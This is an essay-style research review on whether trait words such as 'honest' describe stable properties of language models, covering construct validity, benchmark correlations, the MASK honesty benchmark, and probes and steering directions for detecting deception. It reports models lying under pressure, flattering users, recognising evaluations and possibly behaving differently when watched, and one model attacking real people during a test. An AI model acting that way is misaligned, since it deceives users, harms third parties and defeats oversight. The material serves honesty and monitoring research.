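Human trait words might fit language models better than they fit most machines because models learn from text written by people who already sort one another into liars, flatterers and bullies. In novels, news reports and letters of reference, someone who lies about money tends to lie about other things too, perhaps more reliably than in real life. A model can predict such text more efficiently by representing the kind of person who is speaking. A few thousand examples in later training can then shift the model towards one kind of person. If this explanation is right, we would expect emergent misalignment, and we would also expect it to be absent when a user has a good reason to want insecure code.

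Text about AI seems to have a similar effect. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models from scratch with different amounts of text about how AIs behave. Extra documents about misaligned AIs made the models behave worse, and extra documents about well-behaved ones reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping effect" for the way a classification can change the people it describes. Descriptions of language models can affect them more directly, because the descriptions are part of the training data.

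Developers add to this on purpose by writing down the character they want, using words like "honest", and training the model towards that description. The resulting category is still real. Breeders produced poodles by following a written standard, and you can predict a lot about a dog's coat from knowing it is a poodle. But a breed standard shapes only the traits that judges look at. If breeders select separately for a curly coat and a square build, their dogs will have both even if neither trait depends on the other, and you can't use either to predict the condition of a dog's hips. Similarly, behaviours that are trained separately could occur together in a model without depending on each other, and they might not predict behaviour that wasn't trained.

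Developers might make a model honest by producing one general tendency, or by training it separately against each of the four kinds of dishonesty. The two resulting models could get the same results on a test of those four. They should differ on a fifth kind of dishonesty that the description and the training data left out, and in how their other behaviours change when someone trains one of the four in the opposite direction.

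Even consistency that nobody trained for can be superficial. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small Qwen model choose its own rewards, from 0 to 9, over 600 steps of reinforcement learning, and repeated this 60 times with different random seeds. The resulting personas, which included a party loyalist and a lover of the universe, all differed somewhat, and most were largely consistent across questions. Many of the trained models also claimed to have feelings or to be conscious. But many of them said yes to almost any question, so agreement between their answers could reflect that habit rather than a settled view of themselves.

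OpenAI made the most direct attempt to train good character as a whole, using reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios aimed at traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). It reported broad improvements on other tests of alignment. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the work with their own data. After 100 training steps, the open model GPT-OSS-20B did better in subject areas held out of training and on general alignment tests, and was harder to corrupt with prompts to play a bad character. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data were not good enough for these models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

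The held-out areas tested whether the trained traits carried over to new subjects, which is part of what Doris means by consistency. But the training targeted several traits at once, so the gains could come from one good character or from several separate improvements. Telling these explanations apart would require training truthfulness alone and checking whether corrigibility also improves.

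## What result would show that a trait word picks out nothing

A trait word can fail a single test for reasons that have nothing to do with the trait. To conclude that a word picks out nothing, researchers need it to fail several kinds of test together, in a study sensitive enough to detect what the word describes if it does describe something. The test below combines tests of compression, prediction and intervention with psychologists' work on construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the attribute it is supposed to measure. This combination is not an established procedure.

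Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, discuss traits that nobody can observe directly, which leaves no correct answer to check a test against. They imagine a test that predicts how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety or how much students care about academic success. Under the two interpretations, we would expect different results for students who face a threat to their money instead. Cronbach and Meehl would provisionally accept the anxiety interpretation once many such predictions had proved correct and the rival interpretations had failed.

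### Fix the word's meaning first

Researchers should first write down which behaviours the word covers, how to score borderline cases and what the word predicts. For "honest", they might list the four kinds of dishonesty from the supplement example. They might predict that models that do badly on three of them will do badly on the fourth, and that training against one will reduce the others. They should also say what the word does *not* predict, such as spelling mistakes.

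Without this step, two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same data. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault, while another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. Safety research often leaves its definitions unsettled. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), only 38% of the safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) it reviewed explicitly base their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard.

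### Measure each behaviour in more than one way

If researchers measure every behaviour with the same method, the results may agree only because of the method. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits with several methods and comparing all the correlations. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, take three questions from their approach:

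- Do measures of the same trait correlate strongly, even when the methods differ? This is convergent validity.
- Do they correlate more strongly than measures of different traits? This is discriminant validity.
- Do measures of different traits correlate more than expected just because they share a method?

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) turns similar criteria into pass rates. It measures six narrow personality traits in three ways in language models that simulate users. Two measures of the same trait correlated significantly above zero in 99% of 360 comparisons. That correlation was higher than those between different traits measured by different methods in 79% of comparisons, and higher than those between different traits measured by the same method in 71%.

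The failures were concentrated in a few traits. On two further datasets, respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every comparison, while creative imagination and intellectual curiosity often could not be distinguished from other traits. Psychologists usually class both as parts of openness, so overlap between them may be part of the reason.

Desai and colleagues applied the approach to 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. Among capability benchmarks, those labelled "reasoning" agreed with those labelled "knowledge" about as much as benchmarks that shared a label agreed with each other. Sometimes benchmarks with the same format agreed more than benchmarks on the same subject. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that two tests of sycophancy correlated strongly,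 but two tests of reward hacking did not.

Weak agreement between two tests doesn't show that the trait is missing, because the tests' designers may have meant different things by the word. But it does mean that a conclusion about "honesty" should never depend on a single benchmark with that word in its name.

### Choose situations that really differ

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) suggests that an assessment of a broad tendency is valid only if its results generalise across situations and scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). Researchers should therefore hold out whole kinds of situation, not just some questions from kinds they have already used. For honesty, the held-out set could include a new subject area, a new scaffold, a case where telling the truth puts the model at a disadvantage, and a fifth kind of dishonesty.

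Successful predictions are stronger evidence of a trait when the situations have little in common on the surface. Psychologists developed one scale of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, using psychiatric patients with antisocial behaviour. Cronbach and Meehl note that hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored higher on this scale than other hunters, and that professional actors, as clinicians would have expected, scored higher than other people. It is hard to write a short description of behaviour that covers both groups, so the scale's success with them is better evidence of an underlying trait than success with another group of offenders would be.

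### Compare the word with its rivals

Next, researchers use several descriptions to predict the same held-out results. One uses no trait and predicts the same score for every model. The others use the trait word, the separate behaviours it covers, a general factor such as "aligned", and many random groups of behaviours, each the same size as the group the word covers.

The random groupings are necessary because almost any average of test scores predicts something. They show how much predictive success to expect from a meaningless label such as "dishonest or bad at French". Their tests should be similar in format and reliability to the trait word's tests. Otherwise, a word whose tests are all multiple-choice may predict better than the random groupings for that reason alone.

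Stewart, Botter and colleagues carried out part of this comparison in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026). They asked whether refusing harmful requests is a single tendency, using the responses of 81 models to 398 prompts from the HarmBench benchmark. They hid a fifth of the responses, predicted them from the rest, and scored the predictions by log-loss, which is lower when a prediction gives the actual outcome a higher probability.

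| Description of the models | Log-loss on hidden responses |
|---|---|
| One scale, simpler version | 0.470 |
| One scale, best version | 0.322 |
| Two to ten scales without names, found by statistics alone | about 0.28 |
| Three named scales: direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, copyrighted text | 0.258 |
| Seven named scales, one for each subject | 0.255 |

The best single scale gave the actual outcome a typical probability of about 72%, and the three named scales gave it about 77%. The three-scale description was also shorter, with 1,039 fitted numbers compared with 1,275. These results favour splitting "harmful refusal" into narrower tendencies, but they don't support eliminating it, since the narrower tendencies predict very well.

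Stewart and colleagues also checked whether knowing a model's developer helps predict its responses once its refusal score is known. If refusal is one tendency, two models with the same score should respond alike to a given prompt, whoever made them. Models with the same score but different developers responded differently on a handful of prompts, but most of these differences disappeared when the researchers matched models on the narrower scores. That is what we would expect if the single score had mixed several tendencies, though real differences between developers could also contribute.

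However, the hidden responses came from models and prompts that the researchers had already used for fitting. The study therefore tests whether a description fits these prompts, but not whether it would predict refusals in a new kind of situation.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that researchers measure 40 behaviours in 60 models, and that "honest" covers eight of them. They leave out one of the eight and average each model's scores on the other seven. They use this average to predict the missing score, fitting the prediction on some models and checking it on others, and repeat this for each of the eight behaviours. They then pick eight of the 40 behaviours at random, do the same with them, and repeat the whole process 1,000 times. All the numbers here are invented:

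| Description | Variance explained in new models |
|---|---|
| No trait | 0% |
| Typical random grouping | 25% |
| Broader factor: the average of the 32 behaviours outside "honest" | 27% |
| Finer parts: the seven other honesty behaviours, each with its own weight | 35% |
| "Honest": one average of the seven | 42% |

Of the 1,000 random groupings, 12 explain at least 42% of the variance. Counting the word's own grouping as one more, the share that does this well is

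(12 + 1) / (1,000 + 1) ≈ 1.3%

A meaningless label would therefore be unlikely to do as well as "honest". But random groupings explain 25%, so only the remaining 17 points are evidence for this particular word. The finer parts do worse than the average because 60 models are too few to estimate seven weights accurately. With several hundred models, they would do as well as the average.

If 300 random groupings had done as well as "honest", the share would be about 30%, and the word would look like an arbitrary label. Honest behaviours could still have something in common. If random groupings explained 25% of the variance, all 40 behaviours would share something, including the eight honest ones, which would be a reason to absorb "honest" into a broader word. The comparison would point towards eliminating the word only if "honest" and the random groupings both explained almost nothing.

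The 12 successful random groupings may also be worth examining, since one of them could be a better category than "honest". But the best of 1,000 random groupings succeeds partly by luck, so researchers would have to test it on new data before using it to redefine the word.

### Change the trait by several routes

Stewart and colleagues adopt a definition from the psychologist Denny Borsboom and his co-authors, under which a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and changes in that attribute cause changes in the test's results. Correlations across models can't establish that causal link, so researchers also have to change the trait and check whether the results change.

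Researchers could train one copy of a model against fabrication and another against hiding errors, steer a third, and give a fourth new instructions. They would adjust each method until it raised the honesty score by the same amount, then measure outcomes they hadn't trained for, such as how often users come away with a false belief. The trait has a stable effect if these outcomes change by similar amounts, within a limit the researchers set beforehand. They should also check whether the change spreads more to other honest behaviours than to behaviours outside that group.

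Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar check for school tests. If coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, the test measures something that matters in school, but if only the scores improve, it mainly measures skill at taking tests. Similarly, if training raised a model's honesty score but the model misled users just as often, that would cast doubt on whether the score measures honesty.

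If a method fails to change even the behaviour it targets, the experiment has failed. This isn't evidence that the trait word picks out nothing, because the experiment didn't change the trait.

### From results to verdicts

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The word beats no trait, random groupings and the broader factor in nearly all held-out situations. Its finer parts add little, and different ways of changing it have similar effects. | Keep |
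| The same is true, but only in certain kinds of situation. | Keep for that range |
| Narrower words predict better, and changing one part has little effect on the others. | Split |
| The word beats no trait, but a broader factor predicts equally well, and changes spread just as much to behaviours outside the word. | Absorb into the broader word |
| A different grouping that overlaps with the word does better on new data. | Redraw |
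| The word is no better than random groupings in any range of situations, and changing it has no stable effect, in a study able to detect a modest gain. | Eliminate |

Cronbach and Meehl give an example of redrawing a concept. Someone builds an intelligence test from seven tasks and finds that scores on only four of them, including vocabulary and arithmetic, correlate with each other. He concludes that intelligence is skill with words. Then he finds that scores on a block puzzle explained entirely by gestures correlate with the four, so he has to revise the concept again. Desai and colleagues found a possible case among benchmarks. BBQ is supposed to measure social bias, but its accuracy score ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks do than like other bias benchmarks do.

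We can conclude that a trait word picks out nothing only if every part of the condition for elimination is met. A word that fails in most situations but works in legal questions still describes a local trait. "Honesty" might also fail to predict differences between models because they are all about equally honest, even though making any one of them less honest would have definite effects.

Suppose a model invents a source in one conversation and cites real ones in the next, with no pattern that repeats in new tests. How often it invents sources about medicine one week doesn't predict how often it will do so the next week, or how often it will be dishonest in other ways. Training it not to invent sources on one set of questions has effects elsewhere that vary unpredictably from one training run to another. The word "honesty" would then describe nothing lasting about the model.

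### Narrowing the word after each failure

Someone who thinks "honest" describes a model can respond to any failed test by restricting the word, for example to short conversations without role-play. Some of these restrictions may be right, but if it is always acceptable to add another, no result could show that the word picks out nothing.

Trying many restrictions also produces successes by chance. Suppose "honest" picks out nothing, and someone tests it in 20 separate ranges of situations, counting any result that random groupings would match only 5% of the time as a success. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

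Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers to split a concept or add conditions after a failed prediction, but require them to test the new version on fresh data, because it may fit only the peculiarities of the first sample. They also say that nobody can maintain that a test reflects a trait "in the face of recurrent negative results". For trait words, researchers could agree in advance how many revisions to allow, and add each new exception to the word's description length.

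### Poor measures and small studies

Critics of trait words can mistake a bad measurement for a missing trait. Cronbach and Meehl list three explanations for a failed prediction: the test may not measure the trait, the theory about the trait may be wrong, or the experiment may have been badly designed. The failure alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compares two automatic methods of scoring psychological profiles. Their scores for the same trait had an average correlation of only 0.06. It is at least as likely that one of the methods measured the traits badly as that the people had no lasting traits. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites a finding that the same model's refusal rate ranged from 13% to 58% across benchmarks designed to detect excessive refusals.

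Random error also makes real connections look weaker. If half of the variation in each of two tests is noise, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as 0.3. Tests that are too easy can also hide a connection, because they leave very little variation for a trait to explain. Stewart and colleagues had to set aside three of their four original datasets for this reason, since models passed 92% to 94% of the prompts on average.

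The number of models limits which correlations a study can detect. With 24 independent models, researchers have at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true value is about 0.55 or higher. To have the same chance, they would need about 85 models for a correlation of 0.3 and about 194 for 0.2, the value Hartshorne and May found in children. They would need more if some of the models share a developer.

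The test also needs many held-out behaviours, because even thousands of models can't make up for having few behaviours to predict. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) compared two ways of summarising a model's capabilities, using the results of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. Kearns held out one task at a time and used each method to predict the highest scores on it. The better method had an average error of 1.156, compared with 1.473 for the other, and was more accurate on 12 of the 19 tasks. But the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

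Before researchers conclude that a trait word picks out nothing, they can check whether their study is sensitive enough to detect a trait. They could simulate data in which a trait has a modest effect and count how often their analysis finds it. They could also include a group of behaviours known to belong together, such as three versions of the same test. If the analysis misses that group, its failure to find honesty is very little evidence that "honesty" picks out nothing.

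### Judges who know the word

AI judges often score the answers in these studies, and their scoring can create the correlations that researchers are looking for. Suppose a judge's overall impression that a model is dishonest worsens the model's score for every kind of dishonesty. If this impression accounts for 30% of the variation in each score, the scores will correlate at 0.3 even if the behaviours are unrelated. "Honest" would then beat random groupings, because no such shared impression would affect the scores for eight behaviours chosen at random.

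One control would be to invent a word for a random group of behaviours, explain it to the judge in the same way as the trait word, and see whether the scores for those behaviours begin to correlate. Keeping the trait word out of the scoring would be better still. A judge can check whether a cited trial exists without knowing that the study is about honesty. Different judges can also score different behaviours, so that one judge's overall impression doesn't affect all the scores.

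A judge's preference for a certain style can also make unrelated behaviours look connected. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* cites evidence that starting an answer with an apology can shift judges' preferences by up to 98%. Human ratings provide a partial check. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), three AI models rated all 2,500 responses, but the researchers relied mainly on human ratings of 300 of them. However, a judge may give the same scores as people for different reasons, as in Petrova and Burden's study.

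### Models that suspect a test

A trait should hold across situations, including those in which nobody is testing the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

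Models' ability to recognise tests could distort the results in either direction. If models behave better when they suspect a test, those that are good at recognising tests will do well on many behaviours at once, which will look like a general factor of good character. If honesty tests are especially easy to recognise, "honest" may even beat random groupings for that reason. But if every model recognises the tests and behaves almost perfectly, scores will barely vary, and a real trait will seem to be absent.

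cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, behaving the same way regardless. Anthropic reported that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts in one audit received a score indicating that awareness had shaped a concrete choice. cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

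If a model suspects a test in 96% of conversations, only 40 in 1,000 are left to compare with the rest. If the model misled users in 10% of the conversations where it didn't suspect a test, an estimate from 40 of them would have a typical error of nearly 5 percentage points. Those 40 might also be unusual in other ways. Researchers could learn more by making the same test more or less realistic, or by steering the model's awareness of being tested up and down, and checking whether its failure rate changes.

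When a model suspects it is being tested, its bad behaviour is stronger evidence than its good behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people who had no part in the test it was taking. In simulated versions of the incident, the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

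If a model misleads people when it suspects it is being tested, that is some evidence that it tends to mislead. If it stays honest, it may be honest in general or only when it expects someone to check. So when all the honesty scores in a study are nearly perfect and no grouping predicts anything, researchers should find out whether the models recognised the tests before they consider dropping the word.

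## Honesty put to the test

A test of honesty can easily end up measuring knowledge instead. A model that describes an unsafe bridge as safe may be lying or mistaken, and counting false statements doesn't distinguish the two. Larger models have more factual knowledge, so they would look more honest on such a count even if they lied just as readily.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, keep honesty and accuracy apart by comparing a model's statement S with its belief B, and its belief with the truth T:

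- The model lies if S ≠ B and it intends its audience to accept S.
- The model is inaccurate if B ≠ T.

"Belief" here means the answer a model gives consistently when nothing is pushing it to lie. A model that believes a false claim and repeats it is inaccurate but honest.

Each of the 1,500 test cases concerns a fact that researchers can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A person wrote a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for example by making it a company's spokesperson. The researchers also ask about the fact neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief, and the case can't count as a lie. Another model turns each reply into a definite claim, and a program compares the claims. On a sample of 150 cases, the procedure matched hand-assigned labels 86.4% of the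 time.

Ren and colleagues try to build the model's intent into the scenarios, but the procedure doesn't check it. As a partial check, they asked GPT-4o about its statements once it was no longer playing its role. Its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of the cases they had classed as clearly honest or dishonest.

Among ten leading models, the share of cases with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). In a post about the paper, also titled *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers add that other versions of the honesty score gave weaker negative correlations. They are confident only that honesty doesn't improve with scale, which is enough to show that being honest, as MASK measures it, is different from being well informed.

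### Scores near the ceiling

Newer models lie far less on MASK. On the leaderboard at Scale Labs' *MASK*, which uses 500 unpublished cases, the highest scores are about 96%, compared with 72% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 49% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of a 2026 Anthropic report, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often follows system prompts to assert things it knows are false.

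MASK's honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so evasive replies and cases where the model has no belief count toward it. Scale Labs reports that these make up about 25% to 35% of responses, depending on the model. Suppose two models each lie in 4 cases out of 100, but one tells the truth in 70 and evades in 26, while the other tells the truth in 60 and evades in 36. Both score 96%. This is reasonable if "honest" only means "doesn't lie", but the score is a poor guide to omission, which MASK deliberately leaves out.

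Scores also depend on whether role-play counts as lying. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* uses a version of MASK that excludes obvious role-play. On this version, Grok 4.5 was dishonest in 0.67% of cases and Grok 4.6 in 1.90%. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an earlier xAI model, Grok Code Fast 1, had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. The models and the scoring rule both differ, so these figures don't show how much more honest xAI's models have become.

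### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

MASK measures honesty from what a model writes. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) looked for a matching category in a model's activations by training probes on several kinds of truth and falsehood. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether language models have one direction for truth or several unrelated ones. Ying and colleagues propose that both sides are partly right, because truth directions at every level of generality coexist.

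They collected true and false statements of five types: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. They also built two sets of lies:

- Sycophantic lying: the model answers a science question, then switches its answer when a user with an impressive biography prefers a different one. The honest cases have the same question and biography, but the user prefers the model's original answer.
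- Expectation-inverted lying: the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user now expects false statements, so the researchers count *true* ones as lies.

In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any of the five types of truth worked well on the other four. The same probes were close to chance on both sets of lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types of truth, so it usually ranked true and false statements the wrong way round.

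The probe's failure on sycophantic lying is more troubling for "honesty" than its failure on the expectation-inverted set. Switching to a user's answer is close to one of the four kinds of dishonesty in the supplement example, but it is debatable whether a model lies when it plays a liar and says something true. The labels in the expectation-inverted set are reversed, so a probe that tracked literal truth regardless of the role would have scored near 0. The score of 0.55 suggests that the instruction to play a liar disrupts the signal the probe relies on.

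Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains together, and it did well on every one. They conclude that a general direction exists and that probes trained on a single domain fail to find it.

However, a joint probe can succeed even when the different kinds of lie share no signal. Suppose factual lies move the activations one unit along direction a, and sycophantic lies move them one unit along direction b, at right angles to a. The output of a probe that measures a + b rises by one unit for either kind of lie, although the two shifts have nothing in common. The study also tested its joint probe only on new examples of the kinds of lie it had trained on. Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

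### Why unlike directions can give the same answers

The study also casts doubt on the common practice of counting two directions as separate parts of a trait if their cosine similarity is near zero. A probe trained on definitional truths scored 0.99 on empirical ones, even though the cosine similarity between its direction and that of the probe trained on empirical truths was close to zero.

Ying and colleagues explain this by the shape of the data. Llama's activations have 8,192 dimensions, but nearly all the variation lies along fewer than 100 of them. Two probes can differ greatly in the other dimensions without this affecting their answers. A better measure weights each dimension by how much the activations vary along it:

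similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

where a and b are the probes' directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. For example, take a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8, so they seem nearly opposed. If the data have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the weighted similarity is 91/109, or about 0.83, and the probes will mostly agree.

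The weighted measure explained 98% of the variance in how well probes transferred between domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. The low cosine similarities in the sycophancy studies are therefore weaker evidence than the steering results for splitting the word "sycophancy".

### Isolating general and specific directions

To isolate directions of different generality, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the domains, then deleted its direction v from every activation h:

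h′ = h − (h · v)v

where v has length 1. They trained a new probe on what was left, deleted its direction too, and repeated this several times. The first direction classified between 85% of the logical claims and 100% of the insider-trading cases correctly. After also deleting directions shared by some of the domains, they trained probes on one domain at a time. Most of the resulting directions still worked on their own domain but were near chance on the others.

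Another experiment erased everything a linear probe could use to recognise one type of truth. Probes for the remaining types still worked on their own type, but each now transferred to only some of the others. A mathematical model of these results gave the most weight to directions shared by three to six types, such as one for ethical, definitional and logical truth, a combination no everyday word covers. If the same groupings appear in other models, that would favour redrawing the category over keeping "truthful" or having a separate word for each type.

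Some of the separation seems to come from post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into a chat assistant. Before post-training, probes trained on factual, logical, definitional and fictional truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in two Llama models. Afterwards, it was 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter model. Qwen models showed a similar change, but only when the researchers constrained the probes more strongly. The change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, though the study didn't test whether reversing it would reduce sycophancy.

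### A steering test of knowledge

Ying and colleagues tested whether the directions affect a model's answers by steering Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Their measure was the change in

log P(correct) − log P(wrong)

Domain-specific directions raised this by 0.05 on average, making the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, or about 7%, and the direction specific to sycophancy lowered it even more. The directions that helped did so mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

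By MASK's definitions, this test measured accuracy, because nobody gave the model a reason to lie. Ying and colleagues point out that the questions tested factual knowledge, which suited most of the specific directions, whereas the general direction mixed factual truth with sycophancy. The result shows that the general direction is a bad way to improve Llama's trivia answers. It is still unknown whether it could stop Llama from saying what it believes to be false.

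### Sixteen kinds of deception

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) approached the same problem by trying to detect deception. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B while it repeated simple facts under either an honest or a deceptive instruction. The replies were worded identically, so the probes had to learn the effect of the instruction. The researchers wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, including white lies, concealment, forgery and partial truth, and tested the probes on ten sets of more realistic lies.

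A probe with the standard instruction to be honest or deceptive had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe reached 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 specialised probes for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, but that figure is inflated because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its results. In a fairer test on synthetic examples of each type, the matching probe was among the best three for 8 of the 16 types. If the probes were ranked at random, we would expect this for three types.

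Specialised probes therefore help, but the 16 types aren't all separate in the model. Scores from six probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, had an average correlation of 0.85. Scores from another group, which included probes for both overt lies and partial truths, had an average correlation of 0.53. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may partly detect a shared intention to deceive.

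The standard probe did worse than chance on one set of MASK cases, with an AUROC of 0.374. In one case, the model played a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asked about software faults in the 737 MAX. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for lying. Expectation-inverted lies raise a similar problem, since a statement can be true and still violate the role.

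### Lying with and without an instruction

Many of these probes were trained on data from models that had been told to deceive, but developers mostly worry about models that deceive without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B. Some prompts told the model to fabricate or omit information, and others only gave it an incentive to do so.

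The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. A probe trained on spontaneous deception correctly classified 98% of instructed cases, while the best probe trained on instructed deception correctly classified 89% of spontaneous ones. Training on instructed cases gave much worse results when the task included identifying the type of deception, with only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions classified correctly.

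Steering gave a different picture. The table shows how strongly a judge rated the replies to spontaneous prompts as deceptive, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Change to the model | Fabrication | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 49.7 |
| Subtract the instructed direction | 1.3 | 17.4 |
| Subtract the spontaneous direction | 3.6 | 14.0 |
| Add the instructed direction | 84.8 | 75.5 |
| Add the spontaneous direction | 45.9 | 87.8 |

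Both directions reduced deception by similar amounts, as we would expect from a single tendency. When Luikham added the directions, their effects on fabrication differed much more. These results support using "fabricating" and "omitting" to name things researchers can change, but they don't show that the two belong to a single trait. Each row matches the direction to the behaviour, so the fabrication column shows only the effect of fabrication directions.

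### Lies in the same words as honest answers

A probe may also detect how liars talk rather than the lie itself. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) checked this with cases in which a lie and an honest reply use the same words. A model says "I do not know the answer" both when earlier tests have shown that it knows the answer and when it doesn't know.

Researchers built persona directions by having models play deceptive and honest roles and subtracting the average activations for one role from those for the other. The best direction had a mean AUROC of 0.90 on five sets of lies by Llama-3.3-70B, without training on labelled lies. But when the lies and honest statements had identical wording, it scored only 0.72, and random directions reached 0.73. Much of its apparent success at detecting false denials of knowledge came from recognising the wording of a denial.

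A different direction did better. Al Zami and colleagues compared the model's activations on questions it could answer with those on questions nobody could answer, writing the same denial into its reply each time. This knowledge direction scored 0.79 on Llama and 0.84 on Mistral, above the range of random directions. It barely exceeded that range on Qwen and failed on Gemma. The lies and the honest denials were replies to different questions, so even the successes don't prove that the direction tracks knowledge.

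Al Zami and colleagues include a comparison that the other probe studies lack. They drew 35 roles at random from a large collection, divided them into groups of the same sizes as the deceptive and honest groups, and computed the same kind of direction. They scored each direction by how well a detector built on one set of lies worked on the others. In Llama, the persona direction scored 0.92, while 97.5% of the random ones scored below 0.83. So in that model at least, deceptive and honest roles give a better direction for detecting lies than random roles do. In Qwen, the persona direction averaged 0.44, which is worse than chance, and it still did badly after the researchers got Qwen to play the roles more convincingly.

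Some of their findings conflict with those of Ying and colleagues, for whom pooling domains had worked well. Pooling many kinds of role-play questions gave a slightly worse direction than using the best kind alone, with a mean AUROC of 0.88 compared with 0.91. Unlike Ying and colleagues' probe, the role-play directions were tested on lies from outside their training material, so the conflict is a further reason to doubt that a joint probe's success carries over to new kinds of lie.

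The results on sycophancy are harder to reconcile. In the same Llama model, probes for factual truth had almost no success with sycophantic lies. Yet a direction based on flatterers and blunt critics, with no deceptive roles, transferred slightly better between several other kinds of lie than the deception-based direction did (0.94 versus 0.92, excluding false denials of knowledge). Perhaps playing a flatterer involves a general willingness to say what suits the situation, while changing an answer on a science question involves something narrower, but neither study tests this.

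### Reading a category and using it

A developer might want a direction for monitoring a model or for changing it. The same direction needn't serve both purposes:

| Direction or source | Success at reading | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| General truth direction (Ying and colleagues) | 85% or more correct in every domain | Factual answers slightly worse |
| Spontaneous deception, just before the reply begins (Luikham) | AUROC 0.60 | 86% of fabricated replies became honest |
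| Standard honesty probe (Al Zami and colleagues) | Mean AUROC 0.78 | No clear effect on concealment |
| Persona direction (Al Zami and colleagues) | Mean AUROC 0.90 | Disclosure of a hidden fact fell from 0.48 to 0.20 |

The reading and steering figures for the general truth direction come from different Llama models. Luikham's 86% is based on few scenarios, and random directions also made 35% of the fabricated replies honest. Even so, success at reading and success at steering diverge in both directions. The general truth direction is easy to read but useless for improving factual answers. The activations just before a spontaneous reply hardly show whether it will be deceptive, yet they provide effective steering directions.

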